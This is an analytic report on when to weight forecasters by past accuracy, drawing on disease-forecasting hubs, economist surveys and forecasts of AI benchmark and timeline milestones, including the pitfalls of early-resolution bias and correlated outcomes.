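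Past-season weights did better early in the season, but the adaptive ensemble caught up within about ten weeks. The adaptive ensemble beat equal weights throughout, and its lead grew over the season. Ten weeks of results in 11 areas give 110 outcomes, but these are not fully independent because flu tends to rise and fall in many regions together. McAndrew and Reich suggest starting from past-season weights where they exist.

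These results probably overstate the benefit of performance weights. Only two teams submitted their forecasts in real time. The others produced theirs afterwards, using the data that would have been available each week, but they could design their models knowing how past seasons had gone. Every model also had a forecast for every week, which is rare in a live ensemble.

### COVID-19 deaths and cases

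The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began combining forecasts in April 2020, when nobody had a record of forecasting the disease. Its ensemble became the basis of the CDC's official forecasts. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Hub chose its methods over the next two years.

Teams forecast weekly counts one to four weeks ahead as a set of percentiles, and the ensemble took the mean or median of the teams' figures at each percentile. The Hub scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which averages a penalty over all the percentiles, so lower scores are better. If the actual count is 100 above a model's 95th percentile, the penalty for that percentile is 190, but if it is 100 below, the penalty is 10. For the 50th percentile, the penalty is the size of the error.

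The Hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020. The two usually scored about the same, but the mean occasionally failed badly because one team had submitted an extreme forecast. After Ohio reported a large spike in deaths in February 2021, models' forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude.

This advantage of the median would be smaller for probabilities. If 19 models forecast 100 deaths and one forecasts 10,000, the mean is 595 and the median is 100. If 19 forecasters give an event 10% and one gives it 100%, the mean is only 14.5%.

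To set performance weights, Ray and colleagues divided each model's score by that of a baseline that repeated the latest count, with some adjustment for missing forecasts. They made the weights proportional to exp(−θ × relative score). With θ at 5, a model with a relative score of 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of a model with a score of 1. Each week they chose the θ that would have given the best ensemble over the recent past, with θ = 0 giving equal weights. Because their method uses average scores, it can react as strongly to a short record as to a long one, whereas the exponential weights method uses total scores, so a small early lead has little effect.

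Ray and colleagues tried many ways of setting the weights between July 2020 and April 2021. Training windows of 8 to 12 weeks did slightly better than four weeks or the full record, but not consistently. Separate weights for each percentile made the forecasts worse. Separate weights for each horizon helped a little at one or two weeks ahead and hurt a little at three or four. With a four-week window, only one round of four-week-ahead forecasts has resolved, so there is little data for setting those weights unless they also use scores from shorter horizons.

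On 3 May 2021, the researchers settled on a method that combined the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks, weighted by those scores. They then tested the method unchanged on the next 46 weekly rounds. Performance weights had beaten equal weights for both deaths and cases during development, but in the test they did better than equal weights for deaths and worse for cases.

Reported cases give early warning of deaths, and the best models used them. A few models were consistently good at forecasting deaths, and the ensemble that gave them more weight beat the equal-weight median nearly every week. The Hub adopted performance weights for its official forecasts of deaths in November 2021. Cases have no similar early warning, and the models with the best recent scores were often just extending the current trend.

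### When the trend turns

In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave subsided, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The performance weights moved towards it just as its forecasts were getting worse. Much the same happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, which predicted the rise of the Omicron wave but overshot near the peak.

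Weights based on recent accuracy become outdated partly because forecasts take time to resolve. Suppose models A and B alternate as the better forecaster every eight weeks, and an organiser follows whichever did better on the latest four-week-ahead forecast to resolve. That forecast was made four weeks earlier, so she follows the wrong model for the first four weeks of each eight-week phase. She therefore follows the right model only half the time, no better than chance. If the models alternated every four weeks, she would always follow the wrong one.

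Limiting any single model's weight reduces this damage. In a test on past forecasts, Ray and colleagues found that limits of 20–30% greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly near the peaks of waves. A 30% limit hardly affected the death forecasts, because the weights for deaths were rarely so concentrated. The Hub adopted the 30% limit in January 2022, though Ray and colleagues warn that they chose it in hindsight.

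When Ray and colleagues applied the same method to 32 European countries, performance weights did worse than the equal-weight median for both deaths and cases. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so in many countries most of the ten selected models had submitted no forecasts, and the ensemble relied on the few that had.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, selected models separately for each of five European countries over 52 weekly rounds. Each week they took the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks and combined them with equal or unequal weights. On average, none of these combinations clearly beat the median of all the models. The largest losses were in forecasts of deaths, for which weighting models by performance had worked in the United States.

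The number of past scores available may explain part of the difference. Each week, Becker and colleagues could use about seven scores per model, from forecasts one and two weeks ahead in a single country. The US Hub could use more than 2,000, covering 12 weeks, over 50 states and territories, and four forecast horizons. Many of those scores are related, but together they still provide more evidence than seven.

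Becker and colleagues also built ensembles of different sizes from every combination of the models that had submitted forecasts often enough. Accuracy usually improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models, and more slowly after that. Accuracy also varied less among larger ensembles, so the choice of models mattered less. The researchers conclude that organisers have more to gain from recruiting a moderate number of teams than from trying to pick the best.

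### Influenza since 2022

The CDC has since tested the Hub's weighting method on influenza. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, used forecasts of hospital admissions that teams had submitted live over three seasons. They based the weights on each model's scores over the previous two, four or six weeks and capped each weight at 30%. The table shows the weighted ensemble's score divided by the equal-weight median's score, so a ratio below 1 means the weighted ensemble did better.

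| Weighted ensemble | US 2022–23 | US 2023–24 | US 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
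| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

Performance weights beat equal weights in 23 of the 36 comparisons, but no version did so in all six columns. After two seasons, an organiser would probably have chosen the six-week median, the only version that had beaten equal weights every time. In the third season it did worse than equal weights both nationally and for the states. Frutos and colleagues suggest that longer windows adapted too slowly to that season's several peaks and rapid changes.

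The weighted means did much worse than the median at the national level in 2022–23, with scores two to four times as high. Even with a 30% limit on weights, one extreme forecast can still shift a mean substantially.

Frutos and colleagues waited until teams had submitted at least six weeks of forecasts before calculating any weights. The flu season came early in 2022–23, so some of the weighted ensembles weren't ready before the peak. The participating models also changed from year to year, so the researchers could not use scores from earlier seasons. They say the equal-weight median may still be the best choice until some weighted version does better more consistently. They also suggest testing methods that begin with equal weights and adjust gradually.

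In the 2025–26 season, the CDC's flu ensemble also did well against prediction markets on flu hospitalisations, which opened in January 2026. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) found that the market forecasts ranked at only the 17th percentile among the submitted models on both the Brier and log scores. The best mix of the market and the ensemble, calculated in hindsight, gave the market no weight on either score. Including the market as an equal member among about 30 models would have reduced accuracy little, because one forecast hardly moves a median.

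### A survey with four rounds a year

Evidence accumulates much more slowly in economic surveys. The European Central Bank (ECB) has run its Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter since 1999, with about 90 participating institutions, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). It had completed only 62 rounds by mid-2014, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *ECB SPF Data Analysis* (2014). The participants also varied between rounds.

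In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested whether other ways of combining forecasts could beat the survey's plain average. Their methods included performance weights, optimal weights estimated by regression, Bayesian shrinkage and averages that left out extreme forecasts. Only a few methods beat the plain average for economic growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

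They then applied White's reality check, which estimates how large a lead the best of many methods could get by luck. After this correction, they cautioned against assuming the improvements would continue. The football contest and the flu seasons support that caution, since methods that had done well in earlier seasons failed in a later one.

Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone are more optimistic about weighting forecasters in the same survey. They found that optimal weights perform well even with many forecasters if the weights are positive and add up to one, which acts as a form of shrinkage. But this alone doesn't show that the weights would beat the plain average over the long run.

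A forecaster's advantage can also end after many years. Bertrand Candelon and Francesco Roccazzella found that the ECB was the most informative forecaster of eurozone inflation from 2009 to 2021 but lost that lead in 2022 (abstract in Unassuming Economist's *Evaluating Inflation Forecasts in the Euro Area*). At the end of 2021, its thirteen-year record would have justified giving it a large weight.

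The United States had a similar reversal. In early 2021, the median professional forecaster expected inflation of 2.2% over the next year, and the actual figure was 7.3%. The statistical model in *Deep-π* (2026) would have forecast 3.8–3.9%. When inflation fell again, the professionals did better than the model. Nobody could have used this model in 2021, but the example shows how giving more weight to whoever foresaw a rise can make the combined forecast worse when inflation falls.

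### From weekly counts to AI milestones

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Forecasters | Scored rounds | Missing forecasts | Relative skill | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flu-like illness, 2011–18 | 21 models | Weekly, seven seasons | None | Partly stable between seasons | Better in every season |
| US COVID-19 deaths, 2021–22 | At least 34 models | 46 weeks | Few | Stable among the best models | Better |
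| US COVID-19 cases, 2021–22 | At least 31 models | 46 weeks | Few | Reversed when trends turned | Worse |
| European COVID-19, 2021–22 | Varied by country | 46 weeks | Many | Varied by country | Worse |
| US flu admissions, 2022–25 | 26–30 teams a season | 14, 23 and 21 weeks | Many | Changed within and between seasons | Mixed |
| Eurozone economy | About 90 institutions | Four a year | Many | Changed for inflation in 2022 | A few methods better, more for inflation |

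The US forecasts of deaths and cases are the most useful comparison because they shared a Hub, a period and a weighting method. They differed mainly in whether the models with good recent scores kept scoring well. More scores would not necessarily have helped with cases, because a new wave affected many states at once. If the gap between two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 between any two of 57 states and territories, one week of results would provide only as much evidence as two independent questions.

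Forecasting AI milestones is probably more like forecasting COVID-19 cases than deaths. One new AI system can affect many benchmarks, much as one new variant affected many states. A forecaster who expects rapid progress will do well on questions that resolve during a surge, but may overshoot if progress then slows. Expert panels also lose and gain members, so an organiser would often have to compare people who answered different questions.

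Disease forecasting differs from AI forecasting most in how often forecasts can be scored. Disease models forecast the same kind of count every week in dozens of places, and errors show up within a month, whereas an AI milestone usually happens once. If ten of a panel's questions resolve each year, the panel will need 11 years to reach the 110 outcomes that the adaptive flu ensemble had after ten weeks. AI forecasts also take much longer to resolve. If they take three years and periods of faster or slower progress are shorter than that, the latest scores will always be for forecasts made in an earlier period.

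An AI panel could weight long-range forecasts by scores on questions that resolve sooner, as the COVID-19 Hub did when it pooled scores from all four horizons. But the Hub only had to assume that skill at one week ahead was informative about skill at four weeks. A panel that used one-year questions to weight forecasts for 2030 would have to assume that skill at one year is informative about skill several years ahead, and AI could change a great deal in that time.

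## What the AI forecasts scored so far show about forecasters

The most detailed comparison of domain experts and superforecasters on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, who forecast developments in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

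Over those 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions from their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times that gap, so an organiser would have gained far more from combining forecasts than from knowing in advance which group would score better.

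Having some kind of expertise did matter. The Forecasting Research Institute also put the questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

### Four AI outcomes

The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU has exam questions from dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

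| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Suppose an organiser weights the two groups equally at first, then updates the weights by Bayesian model averaging, treating each group as one forecaster. If the four outcomes are independent, she multiplies the ratios in the last column and gets 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which gives them 98% of the weight. If she counts the outcomes as one event, she takes the fourth root of 65, so the ratio falls to 2.8 to 1 and the experts get 74%. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, they provide as much evidence as 2.1 independent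 outcomes, and the experts get 90%.

If the experts then gave a new AI milestone a 40% chance and the superforecasters gave it 20%, equal weights would produce a forecast of 30%. A weight of 74% on the experts would raise it to 35%, and a weight of 98% would raise it to almost 40%. The 74% weight is easier to defend than the 98% weight because large language models improved at all four tasks together, so anyone who underestimated the models in 2022 was likely to be wrong on all four.

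Even 74% may be too high, because it leaves out the other 34 questions. The experts did better on the four AI outcomes but the groups were about equal over all 38, so the superforecasters presumably did slightly better on the rest. For example, they were closer on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Their median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. They were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year. The machines captured 10,000 tonnes, while the superforecasters expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

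On both AI and green technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. AI then progressed faster than either group expected, and green technology more slowly. An organiser who set weights using the AI questions would therefore have given the experts too much weight on hydrogen, while using the climate questions would have given them too little on AI.

In earlier contests on AI progress, professional forecasters were more accurate than domain experts, the opposite of the tournament's ranking. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict progress on MATH and MMLU, and he repeated the exercise for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters expected too little progress and that domain experts expected even less. These were different experts from those in the tournament, and the conflicting results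 are a reason not to assume that domain experts consistently forecast better.

Two simple rules also did well in the tournament. One forecast no change and the other extended the current trend, and individual participants in both groups failed to beat either rule. There is weak evidence that the participants' median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. On the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

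### A survey with one date for every question

The median forecasts were better in AI Digest's survey of 421 people, which included the related benchmark questions discussed earlier. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Every question was about the end of 2025, so the forecasters had to predict only about a year ahead.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
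|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

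The other three resolved questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time.

About a third of the respondents also gave 80% ranges. Averaged over the seven quantities in the table, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is close to the intended 80% and much better than most experts manage in panels that use the classical model. Revenue was the exception, at 58%.

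Epoch AI compared the half of respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the five benchmarks, the group with shorter timelines had a mean score of −0.014 and the group with longer timelines had a mean score of +0.059. Higher scores were better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

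That calculation allows for luck in who answered the survey but not in which five questions everyone was asked, so it is weak evidence that the groups would also tie on five other benchmarks. People with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher scores. This helped them on Cybench, where the outcome was 20 points above the median forecast, and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified, where it was 7 points below. If every benchmark had turned out like Cybench, they would probably have won clearly without being any more skilled.

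When people answered also affected their rank. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, by the end of 2024 o3 had already passed the median FrontierMath score that earlier respondents forecast for the end of 2025. The median forecast from people who answered after the announcement was about 10% too high.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of some of its own staff, who are known for expecting very fast progress. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3. So 33 of the 40 people ahead of him could have seen the o3 results before answering. A ranking that combines early and late answers therefore partly reflects when people answered.

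Even high-ranking forecasters made errors that the whole group made. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and forecast revenue of only about $17 billion. Like many others, she had multiplied the survey's starting figure for revenue by a plausible growth rate, but that figure was months out of date. No choice of weights could have corrected this error, since nearly everyone started from the same figure.

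### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is younger, and most of its questions are still open, but AI has already passed some of the levels that panellists expected for 2026 or 2030. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compares these forecasts with events up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He also covers forecasts by AI researchers, the public and the heads of AI companies. The table combines his figures with the experts' FrontierMath forecast from Murphy and colleagues.

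| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
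| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts were within his stated range, and two were much too low.

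Panellists made their FrontierMath forecasts in 2025, about an older version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that in June 2026 the benchmark's maintainers corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Those errors might have kept a perfect system below 94% on the older version. The score would still be far above what most panellists expected for 2026, but the correction could change the result for someone who had forecast, say, 85%.

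AI researchers made the largest underestimate. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a December 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply a probability of about 4% by September 2026.

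These researchers may not be the best-informed experts. Only 10% of those invited replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The survey probably underrepresented people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. That 56-year gap between two similar questions is larger than most differences between forecasters. Their estimate for high-level machine intelligence had been 2047 a year earlier and 2059 in the 2022 survey, so even a long record would partly reflect opinions the researchers no longer hold.

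Todd's forecasts show that accuracy on one AI question may reveal little about accuracy on another. He was more optimistic than most panellists about FrontierMath, and he was more accurate. But he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, less than the median expert's 10%, because he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. The panel's question may still resolve "no" for 2027 because of the Clay Institute's waiting period, and his 7% would then score slightly better than the experts' 10%.

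### Early results favour high probabilities

A list of overtaken forecasts can only contain forecasts that were too low. The best score on a benchmark never falls, so a forecast of 60% for the end of 2026 can turn out too low in March but can't turn out too high until the year is over. Todd thinks his revenue forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high, but it could not have appeared on such a list in October.

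Yes-or-no questions with distant deadlines have the same problem. The panel's Millennium Prize question for 2040 can resolve early only as a yes. A quarter of the panel's experts gave a probability above 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. If the question resolves yes in 2029, a forecast of 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% gets 0.49. If the answer is no, neither forecast gets a score until 2040.

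The bias can make a much worse forecaster look far better. Suppose there are 100 such questions, and 30 of the events happen by 2040, including 10 by the end of 2026. A bold forecaster gives each event a 35% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and an 80% chance by 2040. A cautious forecaster gives each a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 30% chance by 2040.

| Questions scored | Bold forecaster's Brier score | Cautious forecaster's Brier score |
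|---|---|---|
| The ten that have resolved by the end of 2026, using the 2040 forecasts | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| All 100, using the forecasts for the end of 2026 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All 100, in 2040 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The cautious forecaster's probabilities exactly match how often the events happen, but they look far too low on the questions that resolve first. Under Bayesian model averaging, the ten early results would favour the bold forecaster by about 18,000 to 1. More early results would push the odds further in the wrong direction, since they would all be yeses.

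The second row shows the remedy. The organiser picks a date, asks everyone for the probability of each event by that date, and scores every question when the date arrives, including those where the event hasn't happened. The cautious forecaster is then ahead after the first period, as she will be in 2040. The organiser has to ask for the earlier probabilities at the outset. With only the 2040 forecasts, the organiser must guess how each person would have spread the probability over the years, and the score will partly depend on that guess.

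The noes matter because there are many of them, even though each is weak evidence. In the tournament, the experts gave Olympiad gold a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The yes multiplied the odds in favour of the experts by 3.7, whereas a no would have multiplied the odds in favour of the superforecasters by only 0.977/0.914, or 1.07. About 20 independent noes with the same two probabilities would cancel one yes, and an organiser who counts only resolved questions may leave out all 20.

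The Olympiad result is probably an example of this selection. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so if no system had done so by mid-2025, the question would probably still be open and not among the 38. Without the Olympiad result, the three benchmarks give the experts 95% of the weight if treated as independent and 72% if counted as one outcome. The bias is therefore small in this case, and uncertainty about how closely the outcomes are related affects the weights much more.

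It could be larger in the tournament's later questions. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave it 9%. If the two groups start with equal weights, a yes would raise the experts' weight to 90%, while a no would lower it only to 48%. The question can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no before the deadline.

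Forecasters who are optimistic about AI progress can also score badly on questions with short deadlines. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved no. AI passed that level within the next nine months. Someone who had given high probabilities for both the end of 2025 and the end of 2026 would have scored badly on the first date and well on the second, so a fair score would have to count both.

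Cotra's forecasts for 2026 limit the bias in a different way. She listed five tasks that AI could not yet do but probably would by 31 December, and five that it probably still would not. She was about 80% confident in each. If AI does a task before December, that counts for her on the first list and against her on the second, so early results can't all favour the same attitude. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check, she reports a clear success from the first list. AI systems solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and several got perfect scores. On the second list, it had become unclear whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI agents had answered more than a dozen open questions, but some people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper.

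### A lead that reversed within a year

Scoring everyone over the same period removes the bias towards yeses, but the period may be unusual. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities within about three years. The project scored the scenario in February 2026. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the project found progress at roughly two-thirds of the expected pace and moved its forecast for artificial general intelligence to between 2029 and 2032.

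By November the team had reversed direction and was forecasting earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The most optimistic member of the team had earlier given a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Now all the members thought it would probably happen in 2027.

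An organiser would have moved weight away from these forecasters in February and back to them in November. The first assessment covers overall progress and the second covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, so actual progress could be behind the scenario on one and ahead of it on the other. Revenue was also ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

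Surveys of researchers show a similar reversal over a longer period. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at 32 milestones that 352 researchers forecast in 2016 and concludes that the forecasts were "just right" overall. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI would need years to write a high-school history essay, but OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. The 2016 record would have given an organiser good reason to trust AI researchers on the timing of the next milestones, but their later forecasts would have been too slow.

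### From short-run accuracy to long-run forecasts

Using short-run scores to weight forecasts of distant AI milestones assumes that forecasters who do well on short-range questions also do well on long-range ones. Some evidence supports this over shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. But the questions were mostly geopolitical, and 300 days is far shorter than the time frame of distant AI milestones.

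Nobody has tested whether accuracy on near-term AI questions predicts accuracy on longer-term ones. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* comes closest, and it found no clear sign that accuracy would carry over to the more distant questions. Deciding which milestones AI had reached also required some subjective judgement.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including existential risk from AI, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Murphy and colleagues similarly found that members of the public who had been accurate in other forecasting studies did not systematically expect more or less AI progress than those who had been inaccurate.

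This doesn't show that accurate short-run forecasters are no better at long-run forecasts. It does show that giving them more weight would change the combined long-run forecast very little. In a linear pool, the weighted average differs from the plain average by

r × c × s,

where r is the correlation between people's weights and their forecasts, c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by the average weight, and s is the standard deviation of the forecasts. If r is zero, the two averages are the same, however unequal the weights are. With 169 people, luck gives a measured correlation a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the organisers could have missed a real correlation of 0.15. If the weights vary as much as their own average (c = 1) and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a correlation of 0.15 would move the pool by 3 points. The true correlation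 could be somewhat higher than the measured one, because 38 questions are an imperfect measure of skill.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to find the people on its expert panel who were most accurate on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. A quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on that benchmark's hard problems by 2030, far above the median forecast. Because AI beat nearly everyone's forecast on this benchmark, the most accurate people will be those who expected the fastest progress. They will probably expect fast progress on other topics too, even if they have no special skill. A fairer comparison would select people on a set of questions that included some where progress was slower than the median forecast, as it was on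 SWE-bench Verified.

Until such evidence exists, an organiser has to assume some correlation between short-run and long-run skill. If the correlation is 0.5 and skill varies equally at both horizons, the organiser should expect only half of a forecaster's real short-run lead to persist. In the earlier example of two forecasters who differ by 20 percentage points, the one ahead after ten questions got a weight of 61%. For a long-run forecast, that forecaster's weight falls to about 55%, and it would be even closer to 50% if the questions were related.

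The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. The organisers can then compare the same forecasters' accuracy over horizons of about three and eight years, on AI and other subjects.

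## Combining forecasts of AI milestones

Until those results arrive, anyone who wants a single forecast for an AI milestone has to choose a method without knowing whose long-range forecasts are accurate. The main published sources all use some form of equal weights, but they differ in what they weight equally and how they pool the forecasts.

### Current practice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel usually reports the median expert's forecast. Before taking the median, Murphy and colleagues weight the responses so that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists each count for 25%, although policy specialists made up 34% of respondents and industry staff only 20%. The weights also correct for other differences between those who answered and those invited. For example, staff of leading AI labs were 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. None of these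 corrections is based on forecasters' accuracy, and they hardly changed the results. The panel reports superforecasters separately and weights them equally.

The panel uses averages instead of medians for questions with several mutually exclusive answers, because medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%. The averages are one third each and add up to 100%.

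AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). For each milestone, half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. To combine the forecasts, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves' probabilities for each year.

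"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", which reports a 2023 survey, gives equal weight to two kinds of question because the researchers didn't know which was more accurate. Some respondents estimated the chance of a milestone within a fixed number of years, and others estimated how many years it would take to reach a fixed chance. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. The combined forecast was 24 years, or 2047.

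The fitted curves can misrepresent individuals, because a gamma distribution has only two parameters and can't always match three answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, the combined forecast barely changed when he used curves that matched every answer exactly.

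Metaculus combines all its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones (*Less Noise, More Truth*). It takes the median and leaves out bots by default. In November 2024 it retired the weighted forecast described earlier, which had a Brier score of 0.107 on questions that resolved in 2021, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary median. A discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a slightly larger gap over all questions, 0.122 against 0.127, and says the gap can be larger for AI.

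Weighting by date makes sense for AI because opinions change quickly, so an average of old and new answers includes some opinions that people no longer hold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's views nine months apart on a scale of AI's impact by 2040, where 10 is the highest. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

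### Equal people, unequal groups

When each person has equal weight, a group's weight depends on how many of its members the organisers recruited. The panel's first three waves had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, so the public would have 78% of the weight in a single pool. Without the public, superforecasters would have 15%. If the experts averaged 40% on a question and the superforecasters 20%, a pool of those two groups would give 37% with equal weight per person and 30% with equal weight per group.

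The number of respondents can also determine how much weight each wording of a question gets. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered about machines doing every task, with a 50% chance by 2047, and 774 answered about machines doing every occupation, with a 50% chance by 2116. Adamczewski treats these as two versions of one question. Pooling every answer equally would give the first version 69% of the weight, so he resamples the answers to give each version half. With that change and a median instead of the average, his combined date for a 50% chance is 2073.

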